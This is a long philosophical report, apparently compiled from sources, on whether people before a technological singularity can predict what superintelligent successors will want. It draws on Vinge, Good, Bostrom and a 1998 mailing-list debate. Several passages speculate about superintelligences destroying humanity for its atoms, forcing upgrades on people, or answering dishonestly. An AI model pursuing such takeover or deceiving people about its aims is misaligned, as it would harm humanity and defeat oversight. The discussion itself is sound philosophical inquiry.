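# The "left of the boom" and "right of the boom" problem: can people before a technological singularity predict what will be wanted and chosen after it?

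## What is being asked, and what would count as predicting?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical change in which minds more intelligent than any present human emerge and begin to determine the course of history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he also claimed that people living before the change cannot see past it. Much of the later argument has been about speed and machinery, but the claim also covers motives. Can people living before such a change say what the agents living after it will want, what will constrain them, and what they will choose?

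In this report, the transition is the technological singularity, and the successors are whoever makes the decisive choices afterwards, whether machines, altered humans or both. One question is whether a civilisation a thousand years past the transition, rich enough to reconstruct its own past in great detail, would care about its ancestors. It might honour them, study them as palaeontologists study trilobites, or never think about them.

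A well-known philosophical argument depends on this question. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Nick Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage (his word, and Vinge's, for our successors and their world), posthuman civilisations hardly ever run many simulations of their own evolutionary history, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation now. Anyone who puts a probability on posthumans declining to run those simulations is forecasting what posthumans will want, or at least what they will permit.

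### The phrase

"Left of the boom" comes from how soldiers talk about roadside bombs. On a timeline that runs from left to right, everything before the explosion is to its left and everything after it is to its right. *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces* (Atkinson, 2007) reports that US Army officers spoke as early as 2003 of moving their effort "left of boom", meaning breaking up insurgent cells before they built and planted bombs. Work "right of boom" meant heavier armour, sturdier vehicles and better trauma care. Most American effort went into work right of boom or into the boom itself, including more than $3 billion for 14 types of electronic jammer.

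The wording varies. Fox News' *CSI Science Joins Fight Against Taliban Terror* uses "left of the bang", and a Canadian officer quoted in Legion Magazine talks of "bringing the fight 'left of the boom'". By 2012 the phrase had spread to domestic policing, and ASIS International's *Left of the Boom*, published that year, applies it to American efforts to disrupt bomb plots at home. The phrase's use for the singularity has no traceable author.

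The bomb metaphor fits a singularity in that one event separates a before from an after, and people can do very different things on each side. It fails in a more important respect, because soldiers left of the boom already know a great deal about what happens right of it. By September 2007 Iraq had seen more than 81,000 attacks with improvised bombs, so surgeons knew the wounds and engineers knew what a blast does to a vehicle. They could also assume that people want roughly the same things just after an explosion as just before it. By contrast, nobody has an earlier singularity to learn from, and the agents that exist after one may want nothing familiar.

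### One word, several claims

The statistician I. J. Good described the basic mechanism in a 1965 article on the first ultraintelligent machine. In a passage quoted by the philosopher David Chalmers, Good defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so if humans design an ultraintelligent machine, it will be a better designer than they are and should be able to design something better than itself. The improved machine can then do the same. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that it would leave human intelligence far behind.

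One might doubt that the improvement will keep repeating. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the series can level off even though every machine in it is cleverer than its designer. For the question about motives, though, it matters more that Good's premises are all about ability. Someone could accept all of them and still have no opinion on whether the successors will care about their ancestors.

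Most writers now use "superintelligence" for what Good had in mind, an agent that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. "Intelligence explosion" is also still in use. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses it for a period of change too fast for human institutions to deliberate at length or learn by slow trial and error.

"Singularity" is harder to define, partly because people disagree about where the metaphor comes from. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces it to mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces it to black holes, whose event horizon hides whatever lies inside. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes an older sense from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote of "singular points",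 such as a ridge between two valleys where an imperceptible nudge determines which way a thing falls.

These pictures imply different kinds of ignorance. A walker on Maxwell's ridge can see both valleys but cannot tell which one she will end up in. If predicting the successors is like that, we can make a short list of things they might want, but we cannot tell which of them they will want. An observer outside a black hole sees nothing of the interior, and if that is the better comparison, we cannot make the list at all.

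In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people to examine Vinge's idea properly. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, reports that he invited 34 people to comment and that thirteen did. One was Bostrom, who complained in *Singularity and Predictability* (1998) that people were using the one word for at least three things:

- Verticality: a point in time at which technology develops extremely fast.
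- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: a point beyond which we can "predict nothing, except maybe what we can deduce directly from physics".

A person can hold some of these without the others. Bostrom imagined a world with mature nanotechnology, which could manufacture nearly anything molecule by molecule, but no superintelligence. He expected very fast progress there but no singularity, because designing complicated machines would still be slow. Eden describes a case that bears more directly on prediction. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and the coming of superintelligence, but denies that the arrival of superintelligence would be a greater break than earlier rises in complexity.

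Bostrom accepted much of what Vinge had said, but he doubted Unpredictability and pointed out how strong it is. The claim is that knowledge of the world after the singularity "cannot be had", not merely that we have little of it. He added that if this were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell what any present action would lead to.

He also thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition. Eden comes close to doing this. He defines the singularity as acceleration plus discontinuity plus superintelligence, and explains the discontinuity as a horizon past which we can neither understand nor foresee events. Defining the singularity this way settles the question before anyone has investigated it. If people did foresee the successors' motives, we would have to say that no singularity had taken place.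 It is better to define the transition by who makes the decisions, and to leave open what others can know about them.

Writers still use "singularity" in different ways. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wonders in *Import AI 458* (2026) how to come to terms with "living through the singularity", which treats it as something a person can experience and describe. *Parting Thoughts*, which closes the essay series *Situational Awareness*, reports that for most people the author talks to in San Francisco, "the screen goes black" at superintelligence. The same passage then forecasts a new world order by the end of the 2030s.

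### Five things one might predict

"What will they be like?" is several questions, and someone might answer one of them while knowing little about the rest.

A prediction can start from the physical and social constraints under which the successors act. Damien Broderick, a writer who also took part in the 1998 exchange, suspected that by the later twenty-first century human history might give no guidance at all, "Except, perhaps, the austere rules of game-theory, and the remote laws of physics." Bostrom gives a social example. If several independent agents compete, economic reasoning should predict some of what they do. In the ancestor case, a simulation uses energy and hardware, and a civilisation with rivals has to take that into account.

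Agents also have instrumental goals, which are things they want because they help with something else. Energy is the usual example. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes a thought experiment about people who find a giant alien machine. If they can see that it harvests and distributes energy efficiently, they can infer that somebody designed it to serve some goal, even if they don't know which. Successors might likewise simulate their forebears for a practical reason, such as learning how other young civilisations behave, without caring about them.

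A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence whose only final goal is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He found nothing implausible about such a mind, except that it is hard to imagine why anyone would build it. Caring about one's ancestors because they are one's ancestors would also be a final goal.

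Someone can know what an agent values or is trying to do without being able to predict its particular choices. Yampolskiy observes that the engineers who built Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, knew it would try to win but did not know which move it would make on a given turn. Similarly, someone might be right that the successors value their ancestors but have no idea which century they would simulate, how often they would do it, or whether they would build a museum instead.

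The last thing to predict is what the successors' lives feel like from the inside. Bostrom asked what the "hyper-blissful experiences" would feel like in a universe arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. In this case we know the final goal exactly, but that does not help us answer his question. The narrator of his "Letter from Utopia", in an extract on the blog Qualia Computing, similarly tells human readers that happiness and bliss are "words invented to describe human experience", and that what the narrator feels lies far beyond it.

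Much of the dispute over unpredictability comes from confusing these five with one another. The claim that we cannot imagine being posthuman is very plausible, but it is about felt experience and does not imply that we cannot say what posthumans will do. Bostrom made this distinction, saying that what posthumans' lives feel like could be as incomprehensible to us as our lives are to goldfish, but that unaugmented humans might still usefully predict many aspects of posthumans' behaviour.

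### How good a forecast has to be

A prediction doesn't have to be certain to count, since nobody is certain even about next year's election. It probably doesn't have to be detailed either. Bostrom discusses the future of humanity in abstract terms, such as whether life from Earth will go extinct, whether it will colonise the galaxy, and whether machine intelligence will surpass biological intelligence. A forecast about motives can be just as general and still be useful.

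A reasonable standard is that a forecast must come before the transition, be definite enough to turn out false, and do better than a guess by someone who knows nothing about the agents in question. "They will do whatever seems best to them" fails because no behaviour could count against it. "They will gather energy from beyond the Earth" passes. So would a 90 per cent probability that they keep some record of their origins, if the forecaster could give grounds for the number.

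Who is right depends on how accurate a forecast must be to count as a prediction. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict an intelligent system's specific actions, and he says this still allows statistical forecasts that beat chance. Unpredictability in Bostrom's sense rules out such forecasts, except about physics. A single well-grounded forecast of what the successors will want, even a coarse one, would refute unpredictability in Bostrom's sense but not in Yampolskiy's.

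Nobody left of the boom can check these forecasts, so any support for them has to be indirect.

### The argument for unpredictability

Applied to motives, the case can be put in four premises:

1. After the transition, minds better than ours will make the decisive choices.
2. What those minds want will depend on concepts and values that we lack.
3. All our evidence about motives comes from before the transition.
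4. That evidence does not carry over to minds of the new kind.

So, the argument concludes, nobody living before the transition can predict what the successors will want or choose.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion covers only what depends on motives. If nothing can travel faster than light, for example, that limit will apply to the successors whatever they value.

Premise 1 is a claim about technology, and the relevant evidence is progress in machine intelligence and arguments like Good's. Vinge did not treat the premise as certain. In a September 1998 message in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, he called superhuman intelligence "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continued. The premise also does not specify who the better minds are. Bostrom remarked that the successors "will be created by us, or might even be us". The closer they are to us,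 the harder premise 2 is to defend.

Premise 2 treats lacking a value and lacking a concept as the same problem, but they affect prediction differently. People can often predict choices based on values they don't share. A lifelong atheist, for example, can predict quite well which of her neighbours will be at Mass on Sunday. Lacking a concept is a more serious obstacle, because a person cannot state a forecast that depends on it. The relevant evidence concerns how far one mind can model a more capable one, and where agents get their goals.

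Premise 3 looks like a truism, and logic alone is almost enough to establish it. Astronomy may provide an exception. If other civilisations have already gone through their own transitions, then what we see or fail to see in the sky is evidence from right of their booms.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which does not follow from premise 3. We can predict tomorrow's tides even though all our evidence about them comes from before tomorrow. To conclude that old evidence is useless, we need a reason to think that the new minds differ from the old in exactly the respects the evidence was about. Vinge asserted something like this in *Technological Singularity* when he described the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded". Two kinds of evidence can test it: the record of how well people forecast motives across earlier upheavals, and results in economics, game theory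 and decision theory that hold for any agent with goals, whatever those goals are.

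## What did Vinge claim, and how did his claim change?

The term "singularity" predates Vinge. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased a conversation with him about the acceleration of technology. According to the passage, which Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

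Von Neumann's remark is about what will end rather than what people can know. People can see that a way of life is finished and still have a fair idea of what will replace it. Vinge had a different reservation, as he thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

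### A chimpanzee and a black hole

Vinge came to the problem through writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) describes its hero as a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, the first experimental subject of intelligence amplification. The obvious sequel would give a human the same treatment. According to an often-told story, *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, rejected Vinge's attempt at such a sequel and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

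An author can write a chimpanzee with human intelligence because the author has human intelligence, but would have to be superhuman to think of a superhuman character's plans and remarks. This is a problem for writing fiction, where the author has to supply each line the character says. A forecaster may only need to know roughly what a superhuman being wants.

By 1982 Vinge had used the word "singularity" in public, on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University. He recalled this in a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024) after Vinge's death. Vinge said the roboticist Hans Moravec told him he agreed with everything except the word. Moravec expected someone taking part in the change to find it smooth and quite intelligible, and said, "I intend to ride that curve." If Moravec was right, the future will be unintelligible only to people who do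 not change with it.

Vinge kept the word "singularity" and used it in a short essay for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a point that we can no more see into than "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". After that, he expected the world to "pass far beyond our understanding". The mathematician Klainerman (2026) quotes this central passage in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, while arguing that nothing built so far comes close to the runaway self-improvement Vinge predicted.

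This is already the strong claim that Bostrom later called Unpredictability, but the reason for it has changed since von Neumann. Progress now becomes unintelligible mainly because of who is making it, rather than how fast it is. The centre of a black hole is a stronger image than its horizon, because the horizon hides the interior only from people outside, while general relativity breaks down at the centre for everyone. The horizon is a much better fit for Moravec's rider, who crosses over and understands what he finds.

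Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) follows people who were inside stasis fields, where no time passes, when the rest of humanity disappeared. They come out millions of years later to an empty Earth and argue over whether the cause was war, an alien attack or an ascent to something beyond humanity. Vinge doesn't settle the matter. Nothing in the characters' situation shows that they couldn't have understood the explanation if a witness had stayed behind to give it, so the novel depicts a weaker kind of ignorance than the *Omni* essay describes.

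### The 1993 paper

Most readers meet the claim in the NASA paper, where Vinge gave several separate reasons for it. One was the experience of his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology could really do. He reported that more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now put it in the near future, and even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to the posthuman era.

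That is decent evidence that such stories had become hard to write. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, for the same reason that Campbell's refusal is, and it comes from people who already believed that superhuman machines were close. Vinge said he would be surprised if such machines arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In a 2003 note added to *Technological Singularity*, the later version of the essay, he still called that range reasonable.

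His second reason is an analogy with the rise of humankind. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection by working through "what if" cases in their heads. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would make our future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what happens a month or two after the event.

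This argument is about how fast problems get solved, not which problems anyone will want to solve. A mind that pursued familiar aims a thousand times faster would still have familiar aims. Vinge saw that speed wasn't enough, and distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would differ in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would arrive at any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life.

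In the paper, Vinge mentions rabbits, robins and chimpanzees to make a point about control. An ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, he argues, any more than humans are the tools of those animals. The comparison of humans with goldfish, now closely tied to his name, is not in the paper. It appears in the 1998 exchange and again in the 2008 interview, where he told Orban that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon.

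Vinge gave a third reason near the end of the paper, and it bears most directly on motives. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. He asked what happens when pieces of a self "can be copied and merged", and when a mind can grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He thought these were essential features of strong superhumanity and would make the era strange however benignly it came about.

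Suppose a mind splits into ten copies in the morning, each with its own task, and plans to merge them again by evening. Whether one copy would accept deletion to save the other nine depends on whether it regards them as itself. This makes its choice hard to forecast, because we often predict what people will do by assuming that they look after their own interests, and here it is unclear whose interests those are.

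Vinge concluded from this that the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame is based on the idea of "isolated, immutable minds" joined by slow connections. But he thought some notions of ethics would still apply, and saw a hint of them in a rule he attributed to I. J. Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He also suggested that minds in that era might need rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

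I think this is the best of his three arguments, because it gives a reason why evidence about human motives might not apply to these minds. But it doesn't establish unknowability. Vinge describes copying and merging in plain English, so we evidently have some of the concepts we need, and with his suggestion about bandwidth he starts to work out how these minds would behave.

The paper also considers whether successors would care about their ancestors. Vinge argued that a mind that stays the same size cannot live forever, because within a few millennia it would only be repeating itself, like a loop of tape. So it has to grow, and he wondered what "fellow-feeling" the larger mind could have for the one it started as. He left the question open. A little earlier, he had described the best outcome as one where humans become their own successors and "our knowledge of our roots" tempers whatever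 injustice occurs. That outcome relies on memory having a softening effect, but the later passage allows that a mind might remember its origins perfectly and feel nothing for them.

Vinge wrote a lot in this paper about a future he considered unknowable. He expected the posthuman world to have plenty of uses for automation of roughly human ability, some of it working inside larger minds. He thought some of these human equivalents might have a single-minded dedication that would count as madness today. He suggested that a creature built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He also thought we could set initial conditions that made things go less badly, though he granted that the right nudge might not be clear. He told readers they could get "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world" by thinking about strong superhumanity.

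Two years later his wording was as absolute as in 1983. In an interview with the editor Kevin Kelly, available online as Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010) and dated to 1995 by Elon University's collection of predictions, he said the event deserves its name because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". When Kelly offered him a round trip through time, Vinge chose to go fifty years into the future. He expected the singularity to have happened by then if his ideas were right. Either way, he said, he would gain good information, which might be profitable if he chose to come back. To bring back useful information, he would have to understand at least some of what he saw.

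### Keeping superhuman minds out of the plot

Because Vinge thought writers could not see past the singularity, his fiction needed a way around it. In the 2003 notes to *Technological Singularity* he admitted that science-fiction writers have "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or for keeping them at a safe distance from the story. The stasis fields of *Marooned in Realtime* are one such trick, and the Zones of Thought, the setting of *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and its successors, are a more elaborate one.

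In these novels the laws of nature vary across the galaxy. Near the core, no high intelligence can exist. The Slow Zone, which includes Earth, lies farther out, and minds and machines there can reach roughly human level but no higher. Beyond it, faster-than-light travel and better automation become possible, but truly superhuman minds, called the Powers, can exist only at the outer edge. In his replies to the 1998 commentators, Vinge explained that technical progress in the Slow Zone saturates within a few hundred years, and that people there look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams". This arrangement lets human-level characters have adventures in a universe that also contains godlike minds. Vinge said it gave him "a playing field" where he could try out different possibilities.

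The superhuman minds in these books vary in how easily people can understand them. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes the chief villain, the Blight, as destroying every sentient culture in its path through the galaxy, which people can easily recognise as a threat. The Zones themselves are at the other extreme. In 1998 Vinge cited them as an example of how humans might fail to recognise a created superintelligence as an intelligence at all, and take it for "just another force of nature". This is a more extreme example of unpredictability than the goldfish, since people would not even think to ask what such a thing wanted. Neither case is evidence, and a thriller needs a menace that its readers can follow.

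### Pressed for an exact claim

In 1996 Vinge wrote a scenario for a British science-fiction convention. He attached it to his 1998 replies as one "possible flavor of unknowability", with a "[sic]" and a smiley. In the scenario, he wrote that the posthuman era is in one sense beyond human knowing, because its major players will be "as gods compared to us", but he then made a case for what those players would be like.

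The scenario starts from the fear that superhuman minds will treat us as we treat animals. Vinge thought this fear came from looking at the wrong part of nature. Bacteria exchange genetic material across very different types, so the losers of a contest often contribute to later solutions. Corporations also compete, merge and split up, and their knowledge can survive when they fail. He imagined a worldwide network of billions of reasoning nodes, many of them superhuman, whose boundaries keep shifting. He argued that when the boundaries between selves are so unclear, losing a contest no longer means dying, and competition becomes "more a sharing in which the losers continue to participate".

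This forecasts how the successors will treat one another and proposes a mechanism. It is less reassuring about how they will treat anyone outside the network, since bacteria swap genes with one another and still infect people.

Pressed to clarify his claim in the 1998 exchange, Vinge reduced it to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible, and its existence would bring "forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Progress can be much harder to understand than past advances without being unknowable. The second point is also only about progress, not about what the successors will want, and someone might understand their aims even if their technology was baffling.

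Vinge acknowledged that he was stating a "mild form" of his view, which he called "still very credible". He still intuitively favoured the strong version, but he conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's contention that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way. He added that he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

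On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect but draw on far richer unconscious processes. Most human mental activity is unconscious too. From outside, a superhuman might look like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge found this "fairly imaginable". If it is right, people could hope to follow a superhuman's aims even when they had no idea how it arrived at its plans.

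Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, took this to mean that Vinge did not literally believe in unknowability, though "for some reason" he still liked the word. That reading leaves out Vinge's statement that his intuition still supported the strong version. Nine days later, after the two-point summary had circulated again, Hanson complained with more exasperation that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

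Vinge had provoked him with a message saying that he liked to speculate about the posthuman environment, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so". The remark is partly a joke, but elsewhere in the exchange Vinge wrote that if the transition turned out to be slow, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death". Such thinking could matter that much only if some guesses were better than others.

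Vinge also returned to Moravec's objection. In a mailing-list debate with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the change as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", because "horizon" suggests that the same person arrives on the other side. He wrote that a child encompasses the embryo it came from, but nobody would describe the child as an embryo that had moved past a horizon. Similarly, Moravec's rider might understand everything at the end of the curve but no longer be Moravec in any sense that mattered to him at the start.

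### Opera and the flatworm

After 1998, Vinge used the milder wording only some of the time. When Blaschke interviewed him for the magazine Strange Horizons, soon after he retired from teaching, Vinge called the later world "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". In his 2005 talk he returned to the milder, comparative wording and described what comes beyond as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

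In February 2007, Vinge gave a lecture for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking on very long timescales. In the lecture, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he described events after the singularity as "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". This is a stronger claim than the goldfish comparison, because a goldfish can at least learn that a human brings food, but it is hard to say what a flatworm could get even slightly right about opera. He added that long-term thinking is therefore impractical in a singularity future, "almost by definition".

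So he gave his audience futures in which no singularity happens, while insisting that he still thought one the likeliest outcome short of catastrophe. All of them begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams". Software never catches up with hardware, huge projects collapse, demand for better chips dries up, and strong AI does not arrive. From there he sketched three courses:

- A return to nuclear confrontation, which ends in one "bad afternoon" and eventual extinction.
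- A golden age, with a population of around three billion and much longer lives.
- A "Wheel of Time", in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He thought this far more plausible than the golden age.

Vinge plotted these futures on charts of population against technological power that covered tens of thousands of years into the past and future. He advised people to study how to lengthen healthy life, make access to space much cheaper, and build settlements off the Earth that could survive without it.

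Vinge repeatedly said "Who knows?" in the talk, so he hardly claimed to see these futures clearly. But he was willing to plan across tens of thousands of years if humans made the decisions, and not across a few decades if something more intelligent did. He therefore didn't see distance in time as the obstacle to foresight.

Vinge broke this rule the same evening. In the Foundation's summary of the talk, he said he was not convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity. He thought they would be wise enough to keep us as a backup, since humans can function without massive connectivity. The host asked how long the dangerous period would last, when the machines were clever enough to kill us but not yet wise enough to keep us. "About four hours," said Vinge. The number was presumably a joke, but the claim that AIs would keep us as a backup is a prediction of what the successors will choose, based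 on an instrumental goal he expected them to have. A flatworm could not make an equivalent prediction about an opera house.

### Did he hold the strong thesis?

Vinge did not consistently claim that the future after the singularity is unknowable. He claimed it in 1983 and backed away from it under questioning in 1998, but some of his most absolute statements came later. In 2008 he told Orban that he was "probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. Nearly twenty years after the NASA paper, in Education Futures' interview *The Singularity and Schools*, he said his position was still the one he had held in 1993, and spoke of "vast and unknowable change". He was still using the goldfish comparison in the 2019 interview that Pesce rebroadcast after Vinge's death in March 2024.

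Vinge's claim varied more with the occasion than with the date. When someone asked him for a definition, he usually said "unknowable" or something close to it. When he had a page or an hour to think about superhuman minds, he made forecasts, including some about motives. When critics pressed him, he weakened the claim to "less understandable".

One defence is that Vinge was offering scenarios rather than predictions. He wrote in 1998 that his conjectures were not consistent with one another, and that this was natural for scenarios. This defence applies where he was playing with possibilities, but not where he said one outcome was more likely than another or gave a reason why the machines would spare us.

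Vinge added another qualification in the Orban interview. Even if he was right that smarter minds are beyond our understanding, he said, it "may be a moot point" if we become smarter ourselves along the way. Moravec had told him something similar in 1982. Becoming smarter would help the people who do so, but anyone who has to say before the singularity what the successors will want still has only the mind they have now.

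## Can a less intelligent mind understand a more intelligent one?

Vinge liked to compare Mark Twain with a goldfish to explain why superhuman intelligence would make change unknowable in a way that earlier technical change had not been, as in a passage that the futurist Max More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. A patient person could explain a computer to Twain, who died in 1910 and never saw one, but nobody could explain one to a goldfish. People could have understood earlier revolutions if someone had explained them, but Vinge thought the next one would be beyond their understanding even with an explanation.

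Premise 2 of the argument for unpredictability is that what the successors want will depend on concepts and values we lack. Much of its appeal comes from the goldfish analogy. The commentators in Hanson's 1998 exchange challenged this premise directly. Vinge noticed that they mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas most people he talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human.

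### Hanson's reply to the goldfish

The goldfish comparison assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale, and that no mind can understand anything about one ranked far above it. Hanson thought this ignored most of what computer science, neuroscience and the study of animals had found about minds, which differ in many ways. He argued that the difference that matters most by far for understanding is whether a system can express a very wide range of claims and work out what follows from them, or can do only a few particular things. A goldfish is the second kind of system, and it fails to understand people mainly because it can't think abstractly about anything.

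To support this, Hanson argued that some very stupid computer programs can understand almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. If so, being much less intelligent than something doesn't in itself prevent a mind from understanding it.

Humans have general language and can reason about things they have never encountered, so how well they understand another mind should depend on how much they know about minds in general. Hanson allowed that the best account of the most competitive new minds might need concepts not yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that we couldn't develop these concepts ourselves or have them explained to us. His example was quantum computers. Physicists had learned a great deal about them in a few years with hardly any hardware to experiment on. He also thought that humanity can handle more complexity than any one person can, since groups already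 run systems that none of their members fully understands.

A few weeks earlier, Hanson (1998) had argued in *Incomprehensible Minds* that we can already imagine a large "zoo of possible minds" using existing concepts. He argued that anyone who believes in incomprehensible gods must hold that the world will start to produce creatures we cannot imagine before it has filled much of that zoo, and that these creatures will be the ones that matter. That is a lot to assume, and Vinge conceded that he had no decisive answer.

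Hanson's argument is stronger against the claim that we could never understand a more intelligent mind than against the claim that we can't predict one. It relies on someone explaining that mind to us, and left of the boom there is no one who can. A surgeon of 1900 could explain germs to a physician of 1600 in an afternoon, and the physician would then understand why the surgeon boils his instruments. But nobody in 1600 could give that explanation, and no physician of that time could have forecast that surgeons would one day refuse to cut with an unboiled knife. Without the concept of a germ, he would have missed the instrumental goal of killing germs, though he could easily have forecast the final goal behind it, keeping patients alive.

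Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, agreed with Hanson. In a July 1998 thread on the Extropians email list, whose members discussed life extension, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, he expected that whatever happens "will very likely be explainable to us" (Sullivan, 1998). He also thought that people who imagined enough possibilities might come close to the truth, but "without knowing it ahead of time". Forecasting depends on the second half of Hanson's claim, that we can develop the missing concepts ourselves, and we would have to develop them before the transition.

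### What a butterfly knows about people

Hal Finney, a software developer, began the same thread with the popular idea that our successors will be to us as we are to insects, so we have no more hope of understanding them than an insect has of understanding a city. He pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything. If so, we can't infer from their failure to understand people how a growing gap between two minds affects understanding.

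To repair the analogy, Finney turned to something insects do have, a model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to, so its instincts must contain a rough picture of its surroundings. Finney thought this picture works fairly well when the butterfly meets a human, since butterflies flee from large animals and some people do try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done even better, benefiting from humans without any notion of what a human is. He concluded that even if we are like ants to the successors, we might predict some simple things about their behavior.

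Finney's insects had help from natural selection that people left of the boom lack. Cockroaches became suited to human houses over a great many generations, as the ones that behaved wrongly there died. Nobody has lived alongside successors yet. The insects' models also often fail when humans do something new, as moths around a street lamp show. A crude model can be enough to get by on, but the insects did not have theirs before they encountered humans.

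Another member of the list, Gerhard Kessell-Haak (1998), preferred to compare us with chimpanzees, which have complicated social lives and some sense of number. He was thinking of enhanced humans rather than superintelligences, and expected them to keep our abilities in a more developed form. He wrote that caged chimpanzees can partly predict what people will do inside the cage, but cannot begin to understand the deeper concepts that drive their keepers.

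A chimpanzee in a zoo is a better comparison than the goldfish, and a less comforting one than Finney's butterfly. The chimpanzee may learn to predict many small daily events, such as getting fruit when a bucket rattles. But it can't foresee a decision that will change its life, such as the zoo sending it abroad next month for a breeding programme, because that decision depends on ideas about inbreeding and extinction.

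Hanson drew a different lesson from the ants. He argued that people usually kill ants because there is no way to ask an ant for anything. If we could offer ants a cup of syrup for clearing the dust from a chalked area, "we'd love ants". Humans can take instructions about nearly anything. Hanson was writing about whether successors would find us useful, but his point also matters for understanding them. Unlike a chimpanzee, which can't ask its keeper about the breeding programme, a person could ask a successor what it wanted. But the successor would have to exist first, and its answer might not be honest.

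When Finney posted his argument again in September, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it. He was then an enthusiast for the singularity and later became one of the best-known people warning about AI. Yudkowsky (1998) thought that only three real questions remained about superintelligences:

- Do they still care about efficiency, so that they have a use for our atoms?
- Do they consider humans valuable?
- If so, would they upgrade us by force?

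If the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no, he wrote, "we're dead". If they value us but would not force an upgrade, we will carry on until we are ready to change. He said that he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and that the arguments changed every month.

All three questions are about motives, and none is hard to understand. Yudkowsky had the concepts he needed but lacked evidence. So someone could show that premise 2 is false and still be unable to predict anything, because people can understand a question without knowing how to answer it.

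### "It is the Will of God"

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who also took part in the exchange, had distinguished three ideas that are called the singularity: a point where rapid progress starts to slow down, a date past which things get too strange to predict, and a "Transcension", in which we become something wholly different and unknowable. He called the third the most dangerous. He complained that too many discussions of it stop at "we cannot predict anything", just as religious believers stop at "It is the Will of God", and he thought it also made people feel helpless. Hanson repeated the complaint, added that Vinge's fans often rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the singularity, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge did not do so, but he replied that he enjoyed such speculation himself and that it would be vital if the transition were slow.

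Sandberg identifies a bad habit of assuming that something is unpredictable, when people could only conclude this after trying to predict it. The claim may still be true, since some things are unknowable and some inquiries deserve to end for that reason.

In the July thread, Eugene Leitl (1998) had trouble believing in a superintelligence that he could understand to any meaningful extent, because "If I could, it wouldn't be an SI, or I would be its peer." This makes a counterexample impossible, since any mind we came to understand would stop counting as a superintelligence. Understanding a mind to a meaningful extent also doesn't make someone its peer. A club player who reads a good commentary on a world championship chess game can understand why the winning plan worked while still being far weaker than the champion.

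### Could some ideas be closed to us?

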